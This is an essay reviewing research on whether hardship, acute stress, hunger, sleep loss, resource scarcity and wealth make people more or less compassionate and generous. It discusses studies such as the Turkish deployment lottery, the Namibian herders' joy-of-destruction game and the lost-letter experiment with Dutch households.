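Lim and DeSteno (2016), in *Suffering and Compassion*, tested whether people who have suffered more are more compassionate, using answers from 224 Americans who did paid tasks online. A 28-item questionnaire covered injury and illness, violence, bereavement, relationships, social stress and disasters, and separately scored how severe, frequent and recent each person's troubles had been. Other questionnaires measured empathic concern, perspective-taking and a general tendency to feel compassion.

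People who had been through more severe troubles described themselves as more compassionate (r = 0.36). How often and how recently the troubles happened didn't predict compassion, but people whose troubles were more recent reported slightly less empathic concern (r = −0.19).

The participants could also give up to $1 of their $1.50 payment to the Red Cross. Those one standard deviation above average in compassion gave about 25 cents more than those one standard deviation below.

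In the second study, 51 students watched a man they thought was another participant. He said he felt ill and had a doctor's appointment within the hour, but he agreed to stay and do 45 minutes of tedious problems. The students could do some of his work or leave by an exit where nobody would see them. Sixteen stayed to help. Students who felt more compassion for him worked longer. Students who had been through more severe hardship again described themselves as more compassionate (r = 0.51).

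Because leaving was so easy, the students who stayed probably weren't just trying to relieve their own distress. But hardship was linked to helping indirectly, in that it predicted answers about empathy, which predicted answers about compassion, which predicted giving. If we take the first study's figures at face value, people one standard deviation above average in past hardship would give only about 9 cents more through this link than people one standard deviation below average.

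Lim and DeSteno point out that compassion can't cause hardship that happened years earlier. But compassion could still affect how people report that hardship. A man who felt deeply for his dying father may describe the death as a greater hardship than his less compassionate brother does.

People often feel less compassion for a crowd than for one person. *Epidemiology of compassion* (Addiss, Richards and colleagues, 2022) describes 2020 experiments by Lim and DeSteno in which participants who had experienced little adversity showed this pattern, but those who had experienced more adversity felt more compassion as the number of victims rose. Lim and DeSteno attributed the difference to confidence, since people who have come through hardship may be more inclined to think they can help.

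Addiss and colleagues found a positive relation between past adversity and compassion in 9 of the 13 tests they reviewed. This count doesn't reflect how large the effects were, and some of the tests came from Lim and DeSteno themselves.

*Investigating the role of adversity and benevolence beliefs in predicting prosociality* (Lim, Poulin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that other conditions matter. It surveyed 359 people and measured their "benevolence beliefs", meaning how far they thought other people were good and trustworthy. Those who had been through more adverse events reported more volunteering, empathic concern and altruism. The link between adversity and altruism was stronger among people who thought better of others.

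Their second study followed 1,157 people over several years. The researchers measured people's beliefs first and asked about adverse events later, so the events could not have shaped the beliefs. People who had been through more adverse events in the past year did more volunteering and charity work, but only if they already thought well of others.

This supports the view that having needs contributes to caring, though people may help for reasons other than fellow feeling. Lim and colleagues suggest that people who trust others may expect those they help to appreciate it and help them in return. Someone who has just had a bad year has good reason to want that help.

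### Sympathy for those who fail

Researchers asked 112 people to consider a bullied boy who had lashed out and injured several classmates. He could choose to have his punishment decided by a teacher who had overcome bullying as a teenager or by one who had no experience of it. Of the 112 people, 99 expected the teacher who had overcome bullying to be more lenient.

They were probably wrong, according to *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care* (Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren, 2015). The first study took place at a polar plunge in Chicago, where people jump into icy water in March. The 54 participants read about Pat, who wanted to do the plunge but gave up while waiting in the cold. They were randomly assigned to read the story either before their own plunge or within a week after it.

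On a scale from 1 to 7, people who had already plunged felt less compassion for Pat than people who were about to (3.5 against 4.6) and more contempt (3.0 against 1.9). These differences are fairly large (d = 0.65 and 0.79), but people about to jump into freezing water may have been nervous and so especially inclined to sympathize with Pat. Giving up on a cold swim is also very different from failing to cope with abuse or war.

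Ruttan and colleagues explain the result partly by the hot-cold empathy gap. When people aren't experiencing a strong feeling such as hunger, pain or fear, they underestimate how much it affects what people do. For example, a dieter who has just eaten may be sure that she can resist cake tonight. The gap also applies to past feelings. A man can remember that his divorce was the worst time of his life but be unable to bring back the feeling. Because of this, and because he knows he got through it, divorce seems easier to cope with than it was, so he may have little patience with a colleague who can't cope with hers.

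Another explanation is that people who have done the plunge know it isn't so bad. To test this, the researchers asked students to judge an employee who had become too exhausted to finish a tiring 20-minute memory test. Students who had just taken the test and were still tired rated his competence at 54 out of 100. Those who had taken it a week earlier rated it at 42, and those who had never taken it rated it at 47. The first two groups knew the test equally well, so knowledge alone can't explain the difference between them.

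The gap between the students who had taken the test a week earlier and those who had never taken it was much smaller. The main analysis combined the still-tired students with those who had never taken the test, so part of the effect comes from the still-tired students' extra sympathy.

In a study of 227 Americans, people who had been unemployed in the past felt less compassion for a jobless man who started selling drugs than people who had never been unemployed did. People who were currently unemployed felt the most. The formerly unemployed also thought unemployment was easier to overcome. They may have forgotten how hard it was, or may have found work again because it was easier for them.

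In a fourth study, 323 people read about a bullied student who either endured the bullying or lashed out and injured others. Participants who had been bullied themselves felt less compassion than others for the student who lashed out (d = 0.44). They thought better of the student who endured it (d = 0.39) and felt slightly more compassion for him, though this difference in compassion could be chance. A history of being bullied made no difference when the student was violent out of grief for a dead sibling, so the participants who had been bullied weren't just harsher about violence or weakness in general.

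These results fit Israelashvili and colleagues' earlier finding that people who have been through similar trouble feel more concern but misread the other person's feelings. They also suggest a drawback to the confidence that Lim and DeSteno describe. A woman who has survived something terrible may be more willing to help others through it, but quicker to blame them if they don't cope.

### Maltreated children

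Children maltreated by their own families seem, on average, to become slightly less caring. *Association between childhood maltreatment and empathy* (Meng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) pooled 46 studies with 23,039 participants. People who were maltreated more as children had less empathic concern (r = −0.148), took others' perspectives less (r = −0.127) and felt more personal distress (r = 0.153). At r = −0.148, someone in the top half for maltreatment has about a 45% chance of being in the top half for concern, so many maltreated people are more caring than average.

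Maltreatment was associated with more distress and less concern, which makes helping less likely because distressed people tend to leave if they can. A single empathy score can be misleading because it counts greater distress as more empathy. This is partly why the overall correlation between maltreatment and empathy was only −0.076.

Maltreatment is also related to callous-unemotional traits, such as a lack of guilt and empathy. *Child maltreatment increases the risk for callous-unemotional traits* (Zhong and Chan, 2025) combined 37 studies with 26,010 participants and found a correlation of 0.183. The correlation was higher for callousness (0.251) and close to zero for lack of emotion (0.050). A callous father may hit his son and also pass on genes that make the boy callous, so these correlations don't show that maltreatment causes the traits, although the paper's title suggests it does.

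The evidence on how maltreated people behave is less consistent. *Childhood predictors of charitable giving and helping across 22 countries* (Nakamura, Woodberry and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which people with more early-life stress were less prosocial as adults. That stress included poverty and unpredictable families as well as abuse and neglect.

Their own survey of 202,898 people suggests the opposite. People who reported being physically or sexually abused as children were 11% more likely to have given money to charity in the past month and 11% more likely to have helped a stranger. For example, if 40 out of 100 people who reported no abuse had helped a stranger, about 44 out of 100 who reported abuse would have. The differences were largest in Japan, at almost 60%, and no country showed clear evidence that people who reported abuse were less likely to give or help.

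The kind of maltreatment may explain some of the disagreement. The survey didn't ask about neglect. In Meng's meta-analysis, neglect was associated with lower empathy (r = −0.128 for emotional neglect), while physical abuse was almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.005). A child whose parents ignore her may not experience someone noticing that she is upset and doing something about it.

The survey's results may also understate the harm. Nakamura and colleagues adjusted for people's relationships with their parents and whether they had felt like outsiders in their families, so they compared abused and non-abused people who had otherwise similar family relationships. If abuse makes people less caring by ruining those relationships, the adjustment would remove much of that effect.

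The survey also measured each kind of helping with a single yes-or-no question. People who grew up with abuse may live in places where they meet more strangers who need help. The researchers calculated that an unmeasured factor would need to raise both abuse and helping by a little under 50% to account for the whole result. That is a fairly small effect, so something the survey didn't ask about could well be responsible.

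### War and cooperation

In the 2000s, economists and political scientists began to report that people who had lived through wartime violence were more cooperative afterwards. Bauer, Blattman and colleagues reanalysed 16 of these studies in *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (2016). Exposure to violence increased an overall index of cooperation by 0.07 to 0.08 standard deviations, which is a tiny effect. The increase was larger, about 0.25 standard deviations, in games played for money with members of the person's own group. At that size, the average exposed person treats their own group better than about 60% of unexposed people do. The effect on how people treated out-groups was close to zero.

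In one study in Sierra Leone, eight years after the violence of the civil war, participants divided rewards between themselves and an anonymous partner. Those who had directly experienced the violence were 23 percentage points less selfish than others when the partner came from their own village, but behaved about the same as everyone else toward a partner from a distant village.

War victims may have differed from other people before the war. Attackers might target a village's leading families, who already go to meetings and organize repairs, and the least cooperative people may die or move away. Researchers tried to account for this by comparing neighbours within a village and by studying people who were too young to be leaders during the war. Bauer and colleagues found similar results across methods but acknowledged that none could fully rule out such differences.

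*Attitudinal and Behavioral Legacies of Wartime Violence* (Barceló, 2025), a much larger analysis, has since weakened the optimistic conclusion. It reanalysed data from 172 studies covering more than 50 countries. The effect of violence on altruism was 0.05 at most and could have been chance. In the studies that came closest to a real experiment, the effect was slightly negative, though that could also have been chance. People exposed to violence did not become more trusting of people in general. They did join more social groups, but part of that finding may come from small studies that exaggerated the effect.

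People's views of the two sides of the war changed more clearly. Those exposed to violence were more hostile to their former enemies, felt more threatened by them and identified more strongly with their own side. These effects were also small, at roughly 0.05 to 0.12, but were more consistent across methods and didn't fade over time. People did not become reliably more hostile to groups that had played no part in the war.

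The two meta-analyses conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Bauer's strongest result was for generosity towards one's own group, which fits with the stronger group loyalty in Barceló's. Barceló's measure of altruism covered charity, hosting refugees and gifts to anonymous people, so it wasn't designed to detect generosity limited to one's own group.

### The Turkish deployment lottery

For decades, the Turkish army drafted almost all healthy men and used a lottery to decide where they served. This came close to assigning people to a war at random, which researchers can't do. About a quarter went to the southeast, where the state was fighting the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed Kurdish separatist group. The rest went to safer places.

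Kibris, Pickard and Uler, in *The impact of exposure to armed conflict on altruistic and parochial preferences*, used this lottery to study how war affects generosity. In 2019 they surveyed men in western Turkey who had served between 1984 and 2011. The men who had gone to the conflict zone were much like the others in height, ethnicity, place of birth and other traits that the war couldn't have changed.

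In the experiment, 1,283 of the men could donate part of 2,500 lira, slightly more than the monthly minimum wage, to a poor family. For half of them, the family lived in Amasya, a province where nearly everyone is Turkish, and for the other half, in Hakkari, a mostly Kurdish province in the conflict zone. The instructions mentioned neither ethnicity nor the war. The men wrote down their donations in private, and the researchers carried out the decisions of two men picked at random.

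Service in the conflict zone made no clear difference to donations overall or to the Turkish family, but it reduced donations to the Kurdish family by 136 lira, when the average donation was 1,635 lira. This reduction came from the men who had been in combat or seen it. They gave 217 lira more to the Turkish family and 226 lira less to the Kurdish one than men who had served in peaceful areas. Conflict-zone veterans who had neither been in combat nor seen it did not show this pattern.

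The comparison by combat experience is less reliable than the one by location, because the lottery didn't decide which men in the conflict zone saw fighting. Braver or more aggressive men may have seen more of it. The men's backgrounds show no sign of this, but height and place of birth are poor measures of temperament.

Service in the conflict zone also made men somewhat more aggressive and authoritarian, and slightly more likely to say that Kurdish identity felt distant from their own. Kibris and colleagues suggest that the cooperation in earlier studies came from the conditions of war rather than from suffering. People in a village under attack need their neighbours, and the cooperative habits they form may last. The Turkish veterans went home to peaceful towns where nobody needed them to cooperate in this way.

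That is plausible, but the soldiers differed from civilian victims. They were all men with weapons and training, and some may have killed people. A woman who hid from both armies could feel quite different afterward. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence against the idea that facing danger makes people more generous to everyone.

### Memory and missing people

About half of the war studies in Barceló's analysis relied on people's own accounts of the violence they had experienced. These studies found larger effects on joining groups and leading communities than studies that used official records or other outside sources. This may be because people who are active in their communities talk about the war more often and so remember more of it. The source of the information made little difference to the results on hostility to former enemies, which is another reason to trust that finding more.

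Self-reports of kindness are doubtful because survivors may want to believe that what they went through made them better people, which could affect how they answer questions about compassion. Of the 82 studies of compassion that Addiss and colleagues reviewed, 87% used self-reports and only 24% observed what people did.

Surveys also leave out the people whom suffering damaged most. Some are dead, and others are in prison or too ill to take part, so the survivors who answer may look kinder than the whole group would. Lim and DeSteno raise the opposite concern, that many trauma studies recruit people who are still in distress or whose troubles are recent, and who may be doing worse than most survivors.

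The Turkish experiment could not include conscripts who had died, but their absence probably matters little. Around 3.5 million conscripts served in the conflict zone, and the conflict has killed about 7,500 members of the Turkish forces. Even if all the dead had been conscripts, they would be too few to change the averages much.

### Who caused the suffering, and who helped

Lim and colleagues cite a study by Vardy and Atkinson (2019) in which people who had lived through a natural disaster, especially those who had seen others in distress, divided resources more generously. Unlike flood victims, who have nobody to hate, war victims often know which group attacked them and direct their hostility at it.

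The effects of war also depend on whether the enemies were neighbours, as they often were in Tajikistan's civil war. Bauer and colleagues report that, years later, people who had experienced the violence trusted others from their own village less, particularly where the opposing sides lived side by side. Yet they were also more active in local groups, perhaps because they could choose which neighbours to join.

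The effect of support is harder to assess, because the meta-analyses of maltreatment and war don't separate victims who received help from victims who didn't. The finding about benevolence beliefs is indirect evidence that support matters, since a child who gets help when she needs it has more reason to think that people are good. Research on attachment, the way people relate to those close to them, also suggests that support matters. In 10 of the 11 tests that Addiss and colleagues found, people who avoid depending on others were less compassionate. Neglect could plausibly teach a child this avoidance, which would help explain why it seems to harm empathy more than physical abuse does.

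## People under stress, hunger and scarcity

Most of the survivors in these studies were no longer in danger when researchers measured their kindness. Someone who hasn't eaten since yesterday has a need right now, which makes them a closer human parallel to a machine that has to keep its battery charged.

Suppose Daniel is that hungry. He may be too preoccupied with food to notice that his neighbour is upset. He may be friendlier than usual because he could use an ally. Or he and his neighbour may want the same loaf of bread, so he has to go without whatever he gives away. Need could therefore make him less attentive, more sociable or more competitive, and which effect is strongest probably depends on the situation.

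### A speech in front of judges

Psychologists often create stress with the Trier Social Stress Test. Participants take a few minutes to prepare a speech, then give it to judges in white coats who show no reaction. Next they do mental arithmetic in front of the same judges. The test raises participants' heart rates and their levels of cortisol, a stress hormone.

The traditional view is that stress prepares people to fight or flee, which should make them less generous. In 2000 Shelley Taylor and her colleagues proposed that stressed people, especially women, may instead "tend and befriend", meaning that they protect their children and seek out people who can help. This should make them more generous.

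In *The Social Dimension of Stress Reactivity*, von Dawans, Heinrichs and colleagues (2012) tested 67 male students. About half took the stress test, while the rest read aloud together in a low voice and did easy counting. Immediately after each task, the men played games for real money with anonymous partners who had done none of these tasks.

In the trust game, the first player decides whether to trust the second. In one version the payoffs, in units of money, were:

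| First player | Second player | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't trust | Has no choice | 14 | 14 |
| Trusts | Shares | 30 | 30 |
| Trusts | Keeps everything | 0 | 60 |

Trusting means giving up a guaranteed 14 units for a chance of 30, so it yields more on average only if the second player shares more than 47% of the time. The men played both roles. In a separate sharing game, they could keep 30 units or split them equally with a partner who had no say.

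The stressed men trusted more, repaid trust more and shared more. Each effect was about 0.6 standard deviations, so the average stressed man scored higher on each measure than roughly 73% of the unstressed men. Stress didn't make the men take more risks in a lottery, which suggests that their greater trust didn't come from general recklessness. It also didn't make them more likely to punish unfair offers. *Effects of acute stress on social behavior in women*, by von Dawans, Ditzen and colleagues, reports a later experiment with 94 women. Stress increased sharing and the repayment of trust, and it made the women wish more strongly for someone close to be with them.

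These results fit the idea that stressed people look for allies, but the partners were anonymous, so nobody could win an ally by sharing. The men may have been following a habit that works in everyday life. Or, having just embarrassed themselves in front of judges, they may have wanted to look decent to the experimenters, who handled their decision sheets. The stakes were also small, since splitting the 30 units cost a man less than 40 Swiss centimes and he was already getting 80 francs for taking part.

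### Stress has no consistent effect

Most other laboratories have not found such a clear increase. Nitschke, Forbes and Lamm (2022), in *Does stress make us more—or less—prosocial?*, pooled 23 studies with 2,197 participants and found almost no difference between stressed and unstressed people (−0.06 standard deviations). The type of stress, the participants' sex and the delay before the games didn't explain why the studies disagreed. Veszteg, Yamakawa and colleagues (2021), in *Acute stress does not affect economic behavior in the experimental laboratory*, tested 192 volunteers, far more than most such experiments, and found no significant effect on altruism, cooperation or nastiness.

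Some individual studies find effects, but in opposite directions. In *Social Value Orientation Moderated the Effect of Acute Stress*, stressed people gave a stranger 37 tokens on average, while unstressed people gave 29. In *Acute social and physical stress interact to influence social behavior*, people who faced only judges or only cold water tended to be less generous than unstressed people, but people who faced both were about as generous as the unstressed group. This is hard to explain with a simple theory, and small studies produce odd patterns by chance.

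Stress may affect people differently depending on how caring they already are. Azulay, Guy and colleagues (2022), in *Empathy Modulates the Effect of Stress Reactivity on Generous Giving*, found that a larger rise in cortisol went with giving more money to a stranger among more empathic people, but less among less empathic people. If that is right, need can strengthen concern that someone already has but doesn't create it. That would support the contributing reading, though when researchers test many personality traits, one is likely to seem important by chance.

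It may also matter who the other person is. In *Tend-and-befriend toward peers, fight-or-flight toward stressors* (2026), Oswald, Dvorak and colleagues gave 121 people the stress test. They then played the money games with other young people and with the judges who had just listened to their speeches in silence. Out of four chances to share, participants shared an average of 2.8 times with a peer and 2.3 times with a judge. They also trusted the judges less and punished them slightly more.

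But everyone in the experiment was stressed, so it can't show that stress caused the difference. People might be less generous to a stony-faced judge even when they aren't stressed. If stress were responsible, the participants with the strongest stress reactions should have distinguished more sharply between peers and judges, but they didn't.

### Squeezing a handgrip for Thomas

Helping a friend move house takes effort, unlike sharing money in a game. *Acute stress reduces effortful prosocial behaviour* (Forbes, Aydogan and colleagues, 2024) tested 91 men with a handgrip like the one in Hartmann's painkiller experiment. On each trial, a man could rest and earn one credit, or squeeze at 30% to 70% of his full strength and earn two to ten. The credits went to him on half the trials and to the next participant, whom the researchers called Thomas, on the other half.

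When the squeeze was fairly easy, unstressed men were about as willing to work for Thomas as for themselves, but stressed men were more willing to work for themselves. At the harder levels, stress made no clear difference to this gap, perhaps because most men already favoured themselves when the work was hard. Once stressed men had agreed to squeeze for Thomas, they squeezed as hard as anyone else.

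So stress seems to have made the men a little less willing to do small favours for a stranger. Men who felt more stressed did less work for Thomas, but mainly if they were more selfish, which resembles Azulay's result. However, this pattern was clear only when the researchers used the men's own ratings of stress, not when they used assignment to the stress group.

Stress might have less effect on how people treat someone they already love. *Navigating Stress*, a paper on caregiving, cites two randomized trials in which researchers put mothers under stress shortly before they spent time with their babies. The mothers' behaviour did not change.

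### Before and after lunch

Hunger is a better test of the claim about needs than a speech, because it signals that the body is running short of something it needs. If feeling a need made people care more about others, hungry people should be kinder, but most people would guess that they are less kind.

*Acute hunger does not always undermine prosociality* (Häusser, Stahlecker and colleagues, 2019) reports four studies with 795 participants. In the two laboratory experiments, participants fasted from 10 p.m., and the researchers fed half of them the next day before the games began. In the largest study, the researchers approached 363 people outside a cafeteria, either before or after lunch.

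Some of the games measured generosity. In the dictator game, for example, one person receives money or food and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has to accept the decision. Others measured cooperation. In the stag hunt, two players each choose whether to hunt a hare alone for a small reward or hunt a stag for a larger one, which they get only if both choose the stag.

Hunger made almost no difference to generosity or cooperation. Across the measures of generosity, hungry people scored 0.11 standard deviations lower, so the average fed person was more generous than only about 54% of the hungry ones. In the cooperation games, hungry people were very slightly more cooperative, but the difference could easily be chance. In the stag hunt, 30 of the 31 hungry players chose the stag, the cooperative option, compared with 25 of the 31 who had eaten, but this difference was not significant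 after correcting for the number of tests. The researchers also described hunger to another 197 people, who expected it to make others less helpful.

We can learn little about starvation from these studies, because a student who has skipped breakfast knows that he can eat in an hour. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull described how the Ik people of Uganda stopped helping one another during a severe famine. His account covers only one group, but it suggests that need may not have the same effect when there is too little food to survive.

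Someone who thinks needs lead to care could reply that a person doesn't have to be hungry now to feel for someone who is, because everyone has been hungry before and knows what it is like. That is reasonable, but it means the memory of need matters more than its current strength, so making a machine's needs more pressing wouldn't necessarily make it more caring.

### After a night without sleep

Lack of sleep is the clearest example of a need making people less willing to help. In *Sleep loss leads to the withdrawal of human helping*, Ben Simon, Vallat and colleagues (2022) asked 23 people how willing they would be to help in various situations, once after a normal night and once after a night without sleep. After the sleepless night, 78% of them were less willing. The average drop was modest, from 3.88 to 3.59 on the questionnaire, and was about the same whether the help was for friends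 or strangers.

The researchers also scanned participants' brains while they thought about other people's characteristics. After the sleepless night, brain regions that people use to think about others' minds were less active. People with a larger drop in activity had a larger drop in willingness to help (r = 0.42). Worse moods and a general reluctance to make an effort did not explain the results.

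The participants knew whether they had slept and may have expected to feel less helpful. They also didn't have to help anyone. In a second study, 136 people kept sleep diaries for four days. They were less willing to help after nights when they spent more of their time in bed awake, but the number of hours they slept made no reliable difference.

Ben Simon and colleagues analysed more than three million donations made through a US charity website between 2001 and 2016. Donations were about 10% smaller in the week when the clocks went forward and people lost an hour of sleep, but they didn't fall when the clocks went back in autumn.

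Donations also didn't fall in Arizona and Hawaii, where the clocks don't change. This fits the sleep explanation, but the estimate for those two states is too imprecise to rule out a drop as large as the one elsewhere. The diary study is another reason for caution. If hours of sleep don't affect helping much, it would be surprising for a single lost hour to cut donations by a tenth.

### Herders on good and bad land

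In these experiments, one person's need didn't put them in competition with anyone. For example, nobody else got the sleep that a tired donor missed. Herders who share grazing land do compete, because grass that one herder's goats eat is no longer there for another's.

*Resource Scarcity, Spite and Cooperation* (Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann, 2013), an early version of *Resource Scarcity and Antisocial Behavior* (2014), compared 120 herders in southern Namibia. Half lived where the land produced 400 to 800 kilograms of plant matter per hectare, and half where it produced less than 100. Herders in both areas belonged to the same ethnic group, spoke the same language and shared their pastures with neighbours. The difference in yield came mainly from the soil, and few people had moved between the areas, so it is unlikely that spiteful people had simply ended up on the worse land.

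Each herder played a "joy-of-destruction" game with an anonymous partner from the same session. Both started with 10 Namibian dollars, about a quarter of a day's wage, and could pay 1 dollar to destroy 5 of the other's. If only one did, he ended up with 9 and his partner with 5, and if both did, each ended up with 4. Destroying money never made a herder richer, but it could put him ahead of his partner or stop his partner from getting ahead of him.

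On the poor land, 40% of the herders destroyed their partner's money, compared with 23% on the better land. The size of a herder's flock didn't explain the difference, so personal poverty wasn't the only reason for it.

Fear seems to be part of the explanation. Among herders who expected their partner to destroy their money, 93% on the poor land and 69% on the better land destroyed their partner's. The percentages imply that about a quarter of the herders in each area expected harm, so scarcity seems to have made them more likely to act on their suspicions rather than more suspicious. Among herders who expected no harm, 22% on the poor land still destroyed money, against 7% on the better land.

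Yet the herders on the poor land were just as cooperative in a public goods game. Each member of a group of three could put up to 10 dollars into a shared fund, and every dollar in the fund paid half a dollar to each member. If everyone put in everything, each received 15 dollars, but a member could earn more by keeping his own money while the others contributed. The herders contributed 4.73 dollars on average on the poor land and 4.45 on the better land, a difference that could be due to chance.

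Prediger and colleagues suggest that people work together when everyone stands to gain, but turn spiteful when there is nothing to gain and they might fall behind. The results fit this explanation well, but the study compared only two areas, and the difference in destruction was just 24 herders against 14.

A newer study by Saleh (2020) found a similar pattern among Syrians in a refugee camp, according to *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026), which reviews experiments with the destruction game. Refugees in districts with fewer facilities destroyed more of other people's money. They were also harsher to people from other districts than to people from their own. The review doesn't describe refugees being assigned to districts at random, so those in the worst districts may have differed in other ways.

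### When need brings people together

Scarcity can give people reasons both to cooperate and to fight, which may be why experiments on shared resources have had mixed results. Neighbours in a dry area, for example, may need one another to dig a well and then fight over the water. Prediger and colleagues cite two experiments in which people took less from a common pool when it was scarce, and one in which Colombians who shared a watershed cooperated less after a severe shortage.

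Need brings people together most easily when they can help each other meet it. A stag hunter, for example, wants his partner to be fit and well fed. But when the amount of food is fixed and a person can't help produce more, whatever that person eats leaves less for everyone else. In rural Tanzania, Miguel (2005) found that more elderly women were murdered after droughts and floods had ruined the harvest. The women came from poor households, and the killers were typically relatives who accused them of witchcraft, despite a shared home and a lifetime of depending on one another.

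How people think about a resource may matter too. Jeon and Mago describe an experiment by Müller and colleagues in which destruction fell almost to zero when the researchers presented the money as the group's common property.

People can also attack each other out of fear when neither wants a fight. In an experiment by Simunovic and colleagues, also in Jeon and Mago's review, about half the participants attacked first when both players could attack, but only 4% did when the other player couldn't. When participants were given a way to block an attack, most of those who had attacked first chose to defend themselves instead. But in other experiments, 11% to 16% of people destroyed a stranger's money even when they were in no danger, so fear doesn't explain all such behavior.

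## People with wealth and power

A bad week or a missed meal doesn't reliably make people kinder, but need could still make them kinder over years. A woman who has long borrowed tools from her neighbours and swapped childcare with them may come to care about them more than a woman who has always been able to pay for help. If need sustains care like this, people with money should care less about others than people without it.

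Wealth is one of several things that protect people from need. Psychologists mostly study social class, or socioeconomic status, which combines income, education and job prestige. Some measure rank by asking people where they think they stand compared with others. Power is control over things that other people want. It doesn't always come with wealth, since a badly paid prison guard has a good deal of power and a lottery winner may have none.

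### Poorer and more generous

Piff, Kraus and colleagues proposed in *Having less, giving more* (2010) that lower-class people look out for others to cope with a harsher environment. Consistent with this, lower-class participants across their four studies gave more to strangers in two money games and favoured giving a larger share of one's salary to charity. They were also more willing to give up time for a stranger who had already wasted some of it by turning up late.

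Two years later, Piff's group reported seven studies in which higher-class people also behaved worse. According to *A 4-study replication of the moderating effects of greed*, they were more likely to break traffic laws, lie in a negotiation and cheat to win. Common Dreams (2012) describes an experiment in which participants compared themselves with people much richer or much poorer than they were. The researchers then offered them sweets from a jar and said that the rest would go to children. Those who had been made to feel rich took about twice as many as the others.

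Piff and his colleagues suspect that wealth makes people feel independent, so they pay less attention to others. That would support the idea that need leads to care. But according to Reed College (2017), Piff has called the original finding an accident. It came from a second look at the data, after the traits the study was designed to examine showed no effect. Patterns found this way are often due to chance, so it is important to see whether this one appears in new samples.

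### Larger studies

Piff's 2010 finding that poorer people give more has mostly not held up. Stamos, Lange and colleagues (2020) repeated two of the 2010 studies with larger samples, after agreeing their methods with the journal's editor and reviewers. According to FORRT's replication database entry *Having less, giving more*, the first closely copied the original money game with Californian students and found no significant relation between class and giving. In one of the two studies, participants gave away about 30% of the money, and poorer ones gave no more than richer ones, the researchers write in SPSP's *Are poor people actually more generous*. They add that differences in time, place or participants could explain why their results differed from Piff's.

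The findings on bad behaviour have held up no better. *Social status and unethical behavior* repeated both field studies from the 2012 paper and found no sign that people of higher status behaved worse. All seven of the original studies found the effect, but Gregory Francis calculated that even if it were real, seven studies of that size would all find it only about 2% of the time (cited in Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle, 2015, *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class*). Unreported failures or flexible analysis are a more likely explanation than luck.

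Compassion is more relevant to this question than driving is. *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries* found little evidence that compassion differs between social classes. If anything, higher-class people were slightly better at picking up emotional cues from the context, the opposite of what earlier studies had found.

Wu and colleagues have since pooled 471 studies with 2.3 million participants in *Social class and prosociality* (2025). Higher-class people were slightly more prosocial (r = 0.065). Someone in the top half for class has about a 52% chance of being in the top half for prosociality, so class is almost no use for predicting how helpful a given person is. The direction of the average is fairly certain with so much data, but the result depends on how researchers measured helping. The table combines figures from the paper and its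 *Supplemental Material for Social Class and Prosociality*.

| Kind of helping | Correlation with social class |
|---|---|
| Behaviour that people reported | 0.104 |
| Behaviour that researchers observed | 0.016 |
| Helping in public | 0.065 |
| Helping in private | 0.016 |
| Helping through organizations | 0.082 |
| Helping strangers | 0.015 |
| Helping acquaintances | −0.045 |

When researchers watched what people did, the class difference nearly vanished, and what remained could be due to chance. Teachers, colleagues and others who rated someone else's helpfulness reported about the same class difference as people who rated themselves, so boasting by rich people probably doesn't explain the difference in ratings. Richer people may do more of the kinds of helping that surveys ask about, such as giving to charities.

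Income, education, job prestige and felt rank all had nearly the same correlation with prosociality, between 0.055 and 0.072. They overlap so much that the pooled figures can't show which of them matters.

### Amounts and shares

Rich people give more money to charity than poor people do, but it is less clear whether they give a larger share of their income. Korndörfer and colleagues cite American figures for 2007 in which donor households with an average income of $10,531 gave 4.3% of it, or about $450, while those with an average income of $158,388 gave 2.1%, or about $3,300. Which group looks more generous therefore depends on whether giving is measured in dollars or as a share of income.

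Both figures leave out everyone who gave nothing, and poor households are more likely to give nothing. Suppose one in five poor households gives 4.3% of its income and three in five rich ones give 2.1%. Counting the households that give nothing, poor households would average 0.86% and rich ones 1.26%.

In household data, Korndörfer and colleagues found that the link between social class and giving reversed when they counted households that donated nothing. Among American donors, the share of income given fell as class rose, then climbed a little near the top. Across all 32,090 American households, it rose fairly steadily with class. The share also rose with class among more than 9,000 German households, including non-donors. In both countries, households one standard deviation higher in class had roughly twice the odds of donating at all.

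Other kinds of help besides money also rose with class. In other large surveys, higher-class people volunteered more, reported more everyday helping, and were more trusting and trustworthy in a money game with a stranger. None of the eight studies found the negative effect that Piff's work predicted.

Even the share of income someone gives isn't a fair measure of how much they care. A family living on $10,000 may need all of it for rent and food, so giving 1% can hurt them more than giving 5% would hurt a rich family.

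### Letters to Joost

A better test would be to ask rich and poor people for the same small favour without telling them that anyone was watching. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop ran such a test in a Dutch city and reported it in *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior* (2021). Wearing the mail company's uniform, they put envelopes addressed to a man called Joost through the doors of 180 rich and 180 poor households. The rich households' wealth averaged about €2.5 million, and the poor households' about €27,000.

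The envelopes were semi-transparent, so anyone could see a postcard to Joost from his grandfather and a gift of €5 or €20. Half the envelopes contained cash, and the others contained a bank-transfer card that only Joost could use. People only had to drop the envelope in a public mailbox to return it.

| Contents | Rich households returned | Poor households returned |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer card | 86% | 48% |
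| Cash | 77% | 28% |

€20 is worth more to a poor family, which could easily explain the cash result without any difference in concern for Joost. The gap was still 38 percentage points with the transfer card, which is harder to explain this way.

Part of it seems to come from financial pressure. Poor households became about 8 percentage points less likely to return an envelope with each week after payday, while rich households showed no such trend. This result fits especially poorly with the idea that need leads to care, because the same kind of household became less helpful as its money ran out.

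The researchers also checked whether poor households had more trouble posting letters. They offered some households €20 for themselves if they posted an enclosed envelope. 60% of the poor households and 69% of the rich ones did, a difference that could be due to chance. So practical difficulties probably explain some of the gap in the main experiment but not most of it. Since 40% of poor households didn't post a letter even when they would have been paid for it, failing to return Joost's card is weak evidence that a particular family didn't care about him.

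In another version, the grandfather's postcard said that Joost was waiting for social housing and struggling to pay his bills. Many of the poor households lived in social housing themselves, so if hardship makes people feel for others in the same situation, they should have returned more of these envelopes. They returned 53%, compared with 47% of similar envelopes in the main experiment, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This version used only 45 households, too few to detect a modest effect.

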